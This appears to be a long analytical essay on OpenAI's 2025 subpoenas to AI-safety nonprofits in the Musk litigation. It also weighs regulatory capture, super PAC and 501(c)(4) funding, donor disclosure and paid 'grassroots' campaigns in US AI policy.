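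Kwon was also dismissive of basic facts about the recipients. He had called The Midas Project "suddenly newly formed". In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore reports Johnston's answer that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". OpenAI's best defence against the charge of indifference is that its lawyers expected to negotiate and did not press further when Encode refused. That may have limited the harm, but a one-person charity that receives a 15-page subpoena cannot know that the sender will settle for less.

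The charge that the subpoenas had an intimidating effect depends on evidence about the recipients and onlookers, not on OpenAI's motives. Calvin called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life", and Johnston found it "a bit scary" that OpenAI had his address. Both men benefit from public sympathy, but there is little reason to doubt them. But their fear doesn't show that they were silenced. Calvin spoke to the San Francisco Standard about his subpoena before Newsom signed SB 53. He held back the details until afterwards, including the demand for his communications about the bill, but he told Goldman that he wanted the debate to be about the bill's merits instead of a fight between Encode and OpenAI. Grimmelmann was predicting an effect when he said the requests would be "chilling".

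Almost any legal demand from a large company, even a justified one, will worry a small charity, so a frightening effect is also not enough to condemn the sender. The charge of intimidation has force here because the critics also argue that OpenAI could have investigated Musk's role with a much narrower demand.

### What OpenAI and Achiam did next

When Kokotajlo exposed the nondisparagement agreements, OpenAI admitted a mistake and moved quickly to correct it. But Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas twice, and OpenAI is not known to have apologized since or promised to send narrower demands. thezvi wrote that he would have let much of the matter go if Kwon had said that the lawyers had overstepped. Kwon called the requests routine, which made Lee's theory that the lawyers were unsupervised less of an excuse, because OpenAI's leadership had now looked at the requests and stood by them.

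According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May 2026, and on 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from the group. Lehane said that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". Objections from staff can therefore change the company's public position, though Transformer argues that the post left out Lehane's part in setting up the network. The post was about Leading the Future and did not help the nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

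Achiam kept his job after his public criticism. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded his seven-person team and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July he announced that he was leaving, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his departure among several from safety work. He gave no sign that his departure was delayed punishment for the criticism. According to 莊's Chinese-language report *OpenAI再失一名元老*, he said that he had been thinking about leaving for some time, that the moment felt right, and that he could go on working towards safe AI from outside a frontier developer. The parts of his farewell post that 莊 relays do not mention the subpoenas. Before he left, he testified in the Musk case that Musk had insulted him during an argument about AI safety.

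## The view that company money distorts AI law on every side

Some critics think AI companies have too much influence over the laws that govern them, and that the public can see too little of it. They would object even if OpenAI had never sent a subpoena. They also worry about Anthropic's money, even though it supports safety bills, because a company that pays to shape a law will probably shape it to suit itself.

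The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the industry persuaded the US government to regulate in line with the industry's own expertise. It cites the research and testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with a government institute in August 2024. But large parts of the industry fought the binding duties that California proposed in SB 1047.

### What counts as regulatory capture

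The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. An established company may welcome an expensive licence, for example, because smaller rivals can't afford one. Later scholars widened the term to include rules that are too weak.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use this wider sense in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Under their definition, capture requires both industry influence and a resulting policy that harms the public interest. Lobbying is therefore not capture if it fails or if it produces a good law.

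They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models. They asked which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies define the problem, for instance as a race with China |
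| Advocacy | 13 | Companies meet officials in private or at dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies supply the money and computing power that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or publicise only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the press, which influences officials |
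| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies reward or punish politicians with money |

Donations ranked low on the list, but the interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future launched. One expert had already cited Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to oppose candidates who would hold the technology back, and said many elected officials took it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

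Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI law against their competitors, and one of those said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at that point. These opinions come from a small sample, and they show which channels the experts noticed but don't measure how much each one changed the law.

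The definition is also hard to apply, because people have to agree on the public interest before they can agree that a company has captured anything. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Two people looking at the same company lobbying on SB 1047 can disagree about whether its veto was capture, if one thinks the bill would have prevented a catastrophe and the other shares Newsom's view that it was badly designed.

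Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the patterns to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. News coverage is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in these ways, but weaker evidence that they succeeded or that the resulting laws were worse for the public.

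### Safety as an argument against regulation

A company can also weaken a law by sounding responsible. Companies adopt safety measures that they control, and legislators then see less need for measures outside the companies' control. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework in which they promise stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. The companies present these tests as rigorous enough to rely on, which makes the voluntary promise look adequate. But they also describe the science of testing as new, and use this as a reason to fund more research before passing detailed laws. Anthropic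 made this second argument about SB 1047 in 2024, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023.

Yew and Judge describe a similar case involving open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California to write exceptions for these models throughout SB 1047. The coalition said the exceptions would protect responsible developers, but they would also have exempted some of its own members from many of the bill's requirements.

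Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety measures are useless or that the companies are insincere, which makes their argument easier to defend but also limits it. The science of testing was immature in 2024, and an honest expert might have given the same advice as Amodei. An argument that helps a company may still be right, so legislators have to check it with people who have less at stake.

SB 53 gives mixed support to the backburning theory. California built the law around frameworks that companies write for themselves, much as the theory predicts. But companies now face a penalty for breaking their frameworks, so the voluntary promises also gave legislators something to enforce.

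### Who brings evidence to regulators

If companies dominate policy through their expertise, we might expect them to give regulators a lot of technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this using public comments, which anyone may send to a US federal agency when it proposes a rule or asks for information. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length.

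Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, and cited 83 percent fewer research articles than websites. They were no more likely than civil society groups to cite their own work, but 64 percent of the in-house research they cited had not yet passed peer review.

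Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how companies capture AI policy. The finding also weakens the argument that lobbying supplies expertise, at least for public comments, the one channel where outsiders can check what companies supply. A company may know things about its models that no published source contains, so counting citations will miss part of its contribution. A company that can explain itself to officials in private also has less need to persuade them in a public comment. The study covers federal agencies, not what lobbyists told legislators in Sacramento or Albany.

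### Who pays for the campaign networks

Four people supplied almost all of Leading the Future's money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses federal filings, shows that the group's main super PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. NOTUS lists the venture capitalist Ron Conway among the main donors in 2025.

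The super PAC passes on much of this money. In the second quarter of 2026 it sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A voter can find out who paid for a Think Big advertisement, but has to trace the money through two sets of filings.

Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) group, does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it at its launch as an offshoot of Leading the Future that would advertise for the industry's legislative programme in Congress and the states. By the end of August 2026 it had about $50 million, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future had said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million,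 while Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics, counts about $81 million in the network's super PACs. Unpaid pledges could explain some of the gap of roughly $60 million. But the gap is close to the amount Build American AI held in August, so donors may have given tens of millions of dollars without being publicly named.

OpenAI says that none of this money is its own. In June 2026 it stated that employees who donate speak for themselves and that it had given nothing to any super PAC, Gizmodo reported. It had also denied funding or supporting Build American AI, in a statement to WIRED quoted by Obsolete. But in May, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the men who run Leading the Future. Leamer may have been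 counting Brockman's personal gift as OpenAI's. If so, OpenAI's denial is accurate, but even an insider did not distinguish Brockman's money from the company's.

On the other side, Anthropic gave Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group at the head of the Public First network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the first gift could not pay for election advertising, as many people had assumed it would. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts are only for public education and policy work. This restriction keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of campaigns, but the gifts can still free up money for election work if the group would otherwise have paid for its policy work from unrestricted funds.

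Anthropic's leaders and staff have made separate political donations. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei gave the money to the Public First super PAC in May. Axios found that much of the $3.4 million the super PAC raised in the second quarter came from Anthropic executives and employees.

Public First also has a lot of money from donors it need not name. Public First Action announced at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from others. Leading the Future's main super PAC is more open about its funding, because its largest donors are on the public record.

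It is less clear what either network gained from its spending. Fortune (2026) put spending in late June at nearly $28 million for groups that favour safety rules and $22 million for those that favour lighter ones, and concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest network spent most of its general-election money in safe seats, and observers told Sledge this was a response to public anger about AI. Spending in a safe seat rarely changes who wins, but it may earn the winner's goodwill, which would give critics of company money a reason to worry even if the advertisements changed no votes.

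### Who pays for the safety nonprofits

Opponents of safety bills have long complained about rich donors on the other side. *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, a 2024 opinion article in The National Interest, accused a billionaire-backed network of steering AI policy in Washington and London.

AI safety groups do have large donors. The largest funder of work on AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds many smaller safety groups and helped found the Future of Life Institute. The institute also received $10 million from Musk in 2015 and a far larger gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021.

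Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, so there is a real financial connection behind the suspicion that safety groups serve its interests. But both men were funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so a wish to protect their investment cannot explain why they began. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter also called for a pause that would have stopped Anthropic's most advanced training along with everyone else's. The connection is a good reason to ask whether a particular group goes easier on Anthropic than on its rivals, but it does not show that the group's view of a bill is wrong, and it is weak evidence about an organisation as small as The Midas Project.

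### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of advanced AI. Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

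The charge that company money distorts AI law has a respectable theory behind it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it. A large company gains a lot from a favourable rule and will work hard to get it, while the cost is spread across millions of people who barely notice. Fear makes this easier, because legislators in a hurry to act rely on whoever already has a draft.

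Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He pointed out that the bill's revenue threshold spared smaller companies, and said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

SB 53's revenue threshold is a strong answer to Sacks's version of the charge. The law requires Anthropic and its largest rivals to publish a safety framework, while a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of regulatory capture, says the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

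One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to pay for it too. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, so a law that requires one costs it little, which gives it a commercial reason to support SB 53. The advantage is modest, though, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, and the law is not bad for the public just because a careful company can comply cheaply.

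Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially from companies that stood to gain by making them, citing Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among others. The same doubt applies to Leading the Future, which Fortune reported would align itself with Sacks's approach to regulation. If paying for influence over AI law is suspicious in itself, the network's donors are open to the charge too. Sacks could object only to influence that produces bad law, but he would then have to show what is wrong with SB 53.

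### Whether donors should be named

OpenAI demanded Encode's donor list while Brockman was helping to fund a network whose nonprofit arm does not disclose its donors. OpenAI can answer that Brockman acted for himself and that his gift is public. But anyone who thinks people should know who funds Encode has the same reason to want to know who funds Build American AI and Public First Action.

US rules on donor disclosure depend on the type of organisation. A super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200, but 501(c)(4) groups usually do not have to name their donors. Most charities also leave donors' names out of their public tax filings, but private foundations must list the grants they make, so outsiders can trace some of a charity's funding through those lists.

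The argument for naming donors is that people judge a message partly by its source. A voter may reasonably give less weight to a warning about "patchwork" laws after learning that an AI investor paid for it. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Citizens United* when it upheld disclosure rules 8–1. Disclosure also lets researchers and journalists look for capture, which is hard to do without knowing who gave the money.

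The argument for donor privacy is that some people will not give if their names become public. An OpenAI engineer might want to send $100 to The Midas Project without her managers finding out. Supporters of unpopular causes have lost jobs and received threats, and opponents can point to a group's donors instead of answering its arguments.

Rich donors can also have reason to fear retaliation. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* relays an NBC News report that the White House was displeased with AI industry gifts to Leading the Future because the network also supported Democrats. Allies of the administration turned to a separate 501(c)(4) group, Innovation Council. A company that depends on federal contracts or export licences might well prefer that the president not know which politicians it supports. But the secrecy that protects a company from retaliation also lets it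 seek favours without the public knowing.

The size of the gift should therefore matter a great deal. Voters would learn almost nothing about who controls The Midas Project from the engineer's $100, and publishing her name could end her career. Someone who gives $12.5 million can change what an organisation says and is far better able to protect themselves. Companies also have a weaker claim to privacy than people do, because they have no private beliefs or families to shield. The RAISE Act's 5 percent rule already applies a similar principle to the owners of large private developers.

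A fixed sum would work better for donors than a percentage, because a few hundred dollars could be a noticeable share of a very small group's income. The sum could perhaps be tens of thousands of dollars, with an exemption for donors who can show a real threat. The rule would also have to cover money passed through intermediaries, or large donors would avoid it by giving through another nonprofit.

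A general disclosure law would apply equally to OpenAI's allies and critics. With a subpoena, the company chooses which critics must disclose their funding, and small donors may be exposed along with large ones. Courts have protections for donor lists, but even someone who favours much more disclosure can object to letting one side of a political dispute decide who must disclose.

### Sponsors in the background

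Secrecy does the most damage when a company pays for a campaign that appears to come from ordinary citizens or independent charities. Build American AI comes close to this. In February 2026 it announced that it had 500,000 "grassroots advocates", recruited through online petitions and other digital outreach, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, roughly a dollar per supporter, on advertisements that asked people to help the United States "beat China" by leaving their contact details.

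Paying to recruit supporters is common, and the people who signed up presumably liked the message. But a legislator who hears that the group has half a million advocates may assume they all care about preemption, when many only filled in a form. The group hid its donors' names, but the industry's involvement was clear because its link to Leading the Future was public from the start.

A California campaign about children and AI is a more troubling case. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, combined their rival ballot measures on chatbot safety for minors. That spring, the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was funding the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which sought the support of child-safety groups, and that some of those groups said they hadn't known this. OpenAI had openly supported the ballot measure, so a well-informed group could have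 guessed that it was funding the coalition. But a charity that lends its name to a coalition vouches for it to parents and legislators, and it can't do that honestly unless it knows who is paying.

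## Were OpenAI's subpoenas seeking evidence or burdening critics?

OpenAI could demand documents from its critics only because it was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk. A request therefore counts as a search for evidence only if the answer could have helped OpenAI prove its claims against Musk or defend against his. Several requests pass that test, but a few are very hard to explain.

### Musk's suit and OpenAI's counterclaims

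Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew the case that June, a day before a hearing on whether it could go ahead, and filed a new one in federal court two months later. He then added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, as a defendant. Fortune (2025) reported that his lawyer told the court he had put about $45 million into OpenAI. Musk claimed he gave this money for a charitable purpose, on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. The court allowed that claim to go to trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

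In November 2024 Musk also asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Encode filed its amicus brief in support of that request, and Law360's list of filings includes an opposition to Encode from Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request on 4 March 2025, so she had already decided the question Encode's brief addressed when OpenAI subpoenaed Encode that August.

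On 9 April 2025 OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships (OpenAI, 2025). Both claims rest on a letter of 10 February 2025, in which Musk's lawyer offered $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit on behalf of xAI and other investors. OpenAI called the offer a sham. It alleged that the investors had shown no evidence of financing, that the price was a joke about a character in a science fiction novel, and that one investor, Ron Baron, had suggested on television that the real aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The company said it had to pay advisers to assess the offer, and that the uncertainty could make raising money more expensive.

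OpenAI described the bid as "only the latest episode in a years-long campaign of harassment". It said the campaign included Musk's posts on X attacking the company, a demand for company records, letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and his support in 2023 for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims on 12 August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

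A secret link between Musk and a nonprofit could have mattered to this case. If Musk had secretly paid Encode to oppose the restructuring, the payment would have helped OpenAI argue that he made his bid to disrupt the restructuring rather than to buy anything, although it would probably have been lawful and would not have shown that the bid was a sham. OpenAI had also asked for a court order against further harassment, so it had to show that Musk was likely to continue, and evidence that he was secretly funding opposition would have helped there too. James Grimmelmann's doubt that Musk's funding of nonprofits was at all relevant to the lawsuit therefore seems too strong.

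This argument depends on Musk's involvement, though, because a nonprofit's private opinion of OpenAI proves nothing about him if he had no part in forming it. OpenAI also gave little sign in its April counterclaims that it had these groups in mind. In 127 paragraphs, it named none of the seven nonprofits and mentioned no state bill. It came closest when it listed the proposed pause as part of the harassment it alleged, because the Future of Life Institute had organised the open letter asking for one.

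### The recipients

OpenAI served its subpoenas over at least two months:

- Encode and Nathan Calvin, early August 2025. OpenAI addressed one subpoena to the organisation and another to Calvin himself, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home on a Tuesday evening.
- The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston, 19 August. A process server from an Oklahoma firm called Smoking Gun Investigations knocked on Johnston's door just after seven in the evening, while he was away in California. Two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for the group, reached him by email.
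- Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in August, and the institute itself on 2 October.
- San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, LASST and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. All four had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October, when Field published her account, but the dates of service are not public.

Encode had filed an amicus brief in the case, but Michael Page pointed out that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not. Kwon's argument about groups that insert themselves into a lawsuit therefore cannot explain why OpenAI chose those three.

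The visits to people's homes are the weakest evidence of intimidation, despite the attention they attracted, because lawyers on both sides of this case sent people to knock on doors. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI in person before a magistrate judge let them use Federal Express. However, she had run the company Musk was suing, whereas Johnston had only criticised it.

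OpenAI also pursued Jeffrey Gardner, an LSAT instructor in New York whose home belongs to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which summarises reporting by the San Francisco Standard, OpenAI called Gardner a "prop" hiding the real identity of one of its opponents. Gardner said that Tesla Place was named after a street he used to live on and had nothing to do with Musk. The episode makes OpenAI look careless, but it also suggests that the suspicion was sincere, because a company that only wanted to burden its critics would have had little reason to pursue an unknown test instructor over the name of the company that owned his home.

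### The nine requests to Encode

Several of the nine requests that thezvi reprinted refer to "You or ENCODE", which suggests they come from the subpoena to Calvin personally. Calvin wrote that OpenAI had separately asked Encode, at its corporate address, about its funders and any communications with Musk. The table paraphrases the nine requests and compares each with what OpenAI had to prove.

| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Link to the counterclaims | Narrower question or better source |
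|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk, his companies or his associates played in founding Encode | Direct, since a group that Musk set up could be part of his campaign | A yes-or-no question to Encode, then Musk's own records |
| 2 | Documents on any involvement by Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg in Encode's work on OpenAI or the lawsuit, including lobbying | Direct for Musk, plausible for Meta because of the bid, weak for the institute unless it was acting for Musk | The same request, limited to Musk and people acting for him or with him |
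| 3 | All communications with those people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | As for request 2 | Only messages that concern Musk, his lawsuit or his bid |
| 4 | Documents on any gift, grant, loan or investment from Musk, direct or indirect, including ones that never went ahead | Direct | Already narrow |
| 5 | Documents sufficient to show every funder, with amounts and dates | Only if Musk had paid through someone else | Large gifts since Musk founded xAI, for OpenAI's outside lawyers only |
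| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it | None without Musk, and requests 2 and 3 already covered his involvement | Requests 2 and 3, plus OpenAI's own records of its governance |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI, including any about Musk's involvement | None for the bill itself, some if Musk was secretly behind it | The part about Musk alone |
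| 8 | Documents on any part Musk played in an open letter about the restructuring | Direct, since OpenAI accused him of a coordinated press campaign | The Midas Project, which organised the letter |
| 9 | All documents on the February 2025 bid or any other bid for OpenAI | Direct, since both counterclaims rest on the bid | Musk, xAI and the other investors |

One would expect requests 1, 4, 8 and 9 from a company with these counterclaims. OpenAI sensibly named Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had joined Musk's suit as a plaintiff, because Musk might have acted through either of them. If Calvin was right that Encode had no contact with Musk, he could have answered all four requests in a sentence or two.

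In Requests 2 and 3, OpenAI wrongly treated the Future of Life Institute as if it were Musk. The institute had taken $10 million from him a decade earlier, which is a reason to ask whether he was still involved. But it also campaigns on AI, as Encode does, and the two groups could easily exchange messages about OpenAI every week. OpenAI would have received all of those messages, even those that didn't mention Musk.

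OpenAI's demand that Encode identify every funder would have taken less work to meet than it sounds. It asked for "documents sufficient to show" the funders, meaning enough to establish who they were, so Encode could have sent a list instead of all its bank records. But OpenAI set no minimum sum or starting date, so the list would have included someone who once gave $50 as well as Encode's largest funder. The possibility that Musk had paid through an intermediary justifies looking beyond gifts in his own name, but not at gifts too small to fund a policy campaign. A list of gifts above $10,000 since March 2023, when Musk incorporated xAI, would have included almost any payment worth hiding. The judge could also have restricted the list to OpenAI's outside lawyers, who could then have checked it without showing the company who funds its critics.

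The demand for everything about OpenAI's structure was much broader. Encode was campaigning against the restructuring, so the request covered most of its work on the company, including drafts, strategy and conversations with former employees. OpenAI's best defence is that a hidden campaign might leave documents that never mention Musk, such as a consultant's memo with arguments that also appear in his court filings. But OpenAI could have found such a memo by requesting only documents that came from outside consultants or that helped Encode prepare its brief. It did not need Encode's internal discussion of OpenAI's structure to learn whether Musk was funding Encode's work.

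The demand about SB 53 had even less connection to the suit. OpenAI asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI" and mentioned Musk's involvement only as an example, after the word "including". A request limited to Musk's involvement would have been reasonable. Under the request as written, Calvin would have had to hand over texts and emails with legislators about a bill that OpenAI was trying to change.

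SB 53 would have been an odd way for Musk to hurt OpenAI, because the bill's rules for frontier developers apply to xAI as well. In his own explanation, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's efforts "connected to both this lawsuit and SB53". A litigant would ask about funding connected to the lawsuit. But OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk gave it no reason to ask who funded Encode's work on SB 53, which is something a company asks about its political opponents.

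### What OpenAI asked the others

The Midas Project's subpoena was nearly identical to Encode's, The Decoder reported, but it left out SB 53 and added a request about potential investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. OpenAI again asked for every funding source and all documents about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. More than 10,000 people had signed the group's open letter, and the files included private information about them.

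The San Francisco Foundation had a similar experience. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, told Field that OpenAI asked a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, then demanded everything the foundation held on OpenAI's structure. The foundation was asking California's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Bell thought OpenAI was trying to find out "what we're doing strategically".

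She may be right, but OpenAI made much the same demand of Meta, one of the world's largest companies. It asked for documents on "any actual or potential restructuring or recapitalization of OpenAI", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's lawyers invented the request to punish small charities. They seem to have sent a standard paragraph about restructuring to anyone they suspected of helping Musk. If so, they were careless to send it to a group with one employee, but they weren't singling the group out.

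The requests about bills varied by recipient, so standard legal language can't explain them. OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for all documents on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring. It asked Encode about SB 53 and did not ask Johnston about any bill. Somebody must have looked at what each group had worked on and chosen the bills to match. Kwon is right that lawyers routinely write "all", but that explains only how much OpenAI asked for about each bill, not why it asked about legislation.

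The request about AB 501 is the easiest of the three to defend. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to stop its restructuring, and the bill would have blocked the restructuring, so secret support for it would have fitted the alleged campaign. The connection to SB 1047 is weaker. Musk supported that bill in August 2024, but he did so publicly rather than hiding behind a nonprofit, and Newsom had vetoed it months before the February bid. OpenAI would have needed specific evidence about SB 53 to make that request relevant, and it has not pointed to any.

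### Objections, costs and silence

Encode said it had no documents matching some requests and refused others, as Kwon confirmed. Lawyers told Johnston that the requests to him were unreasonable, and he also withheld documents. No one has reported that OpenAI asked a court to enforce any of the nonprofit subpoenas. The main case's docket might not show such a motion, because a party usually has to file it in the district where the recipient must comply, which for Johnston could be in Oklahoma.

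The subpoenas still burdened their recipients. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He had not handed over the documents, lost a motion or said anything false, so the subpoena alone seems to have put insurers off.

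OpenAI treated Meta differently. When Meta objected to its subpoena in July, OpenAI asked the judge to order Meta to comply. According to StratNews Global, Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and xAI, and that Meta's own communications about the restructuring were irrelevant "even as narrowed". That phrase supports Kwon's claim that lawyers narrow their requests during a dispute, since OpenAI had evidently done so with Meta. OpenAI may have been willing to do the same for Encode, although Calvin says it never replied to Encode's objection.

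Meta was also a much better source of evidence than Encode. Fortune (2025) reported, citing OpenAI's filing, that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. OpenAI has never pointed to a similar contact between Musk and Encode.

OpenAI may have sent the subpoenas it didn't fight to enforce only to cause trouble, but its silence after Encode objected could also mean that it accepted Encode's answers, lost interest or never expected much. A magistrate judge's decision at the end of August also made it harder for OpenAI to continue.

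### What the judge criticised

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, and thezvi wrote that the judge had admonished the company for how far its demands went. Both mentioned this while discussing the nonprofit subpoenas, so a reader could easily assume the judge had read and condemned those subpoenas.

The remark instead concerned evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI and his earlier plans for the company. The court had allowed OpenAI to gather this evidence but was reconsidering that permission in August 2025. The judge objected to how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Musk's lawyers had complained that OpenAI already had documents from Musk and xAI about the bid, and that the rest of its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, Malay Mail (2025) reported. OpenAI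 answered that its requests "span weeks, not years", and that it needed to question Musk and the other bidders under oath because Musk's side claimed that they had communicated mainly by talking. That claim was a good reason to question the bidders, but it also made a nonprofit's email less likely to contain anything about the bid.

The magistrate judge then ruled that further discovery on the bid, and on any part Meta and Zuckerberg had in it, would have to wait (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 29 August 2025). The judge's criticism therefore concerned OpenAI's discovery on Musk's bid in general. The judge may have had the nonprofit subpoenas in mind too, since OpenAI had asked Encode about both the bid and Meta, but no public account of the remark or the ruling confirms this. No one has reported a ruling on whether the nonprofit subpoenas were proper.

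The judges were also tired of how both sides were fighting. In July, Gonzalez Rogers had struck out 16 of OpenAI's defences in a two-page order and criticised both Musk and OpenAI, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025). This gives some support to the theory that the subpoenas came from lawyers who were overdoing everything. It does not explain the requests about bills, which took some research.

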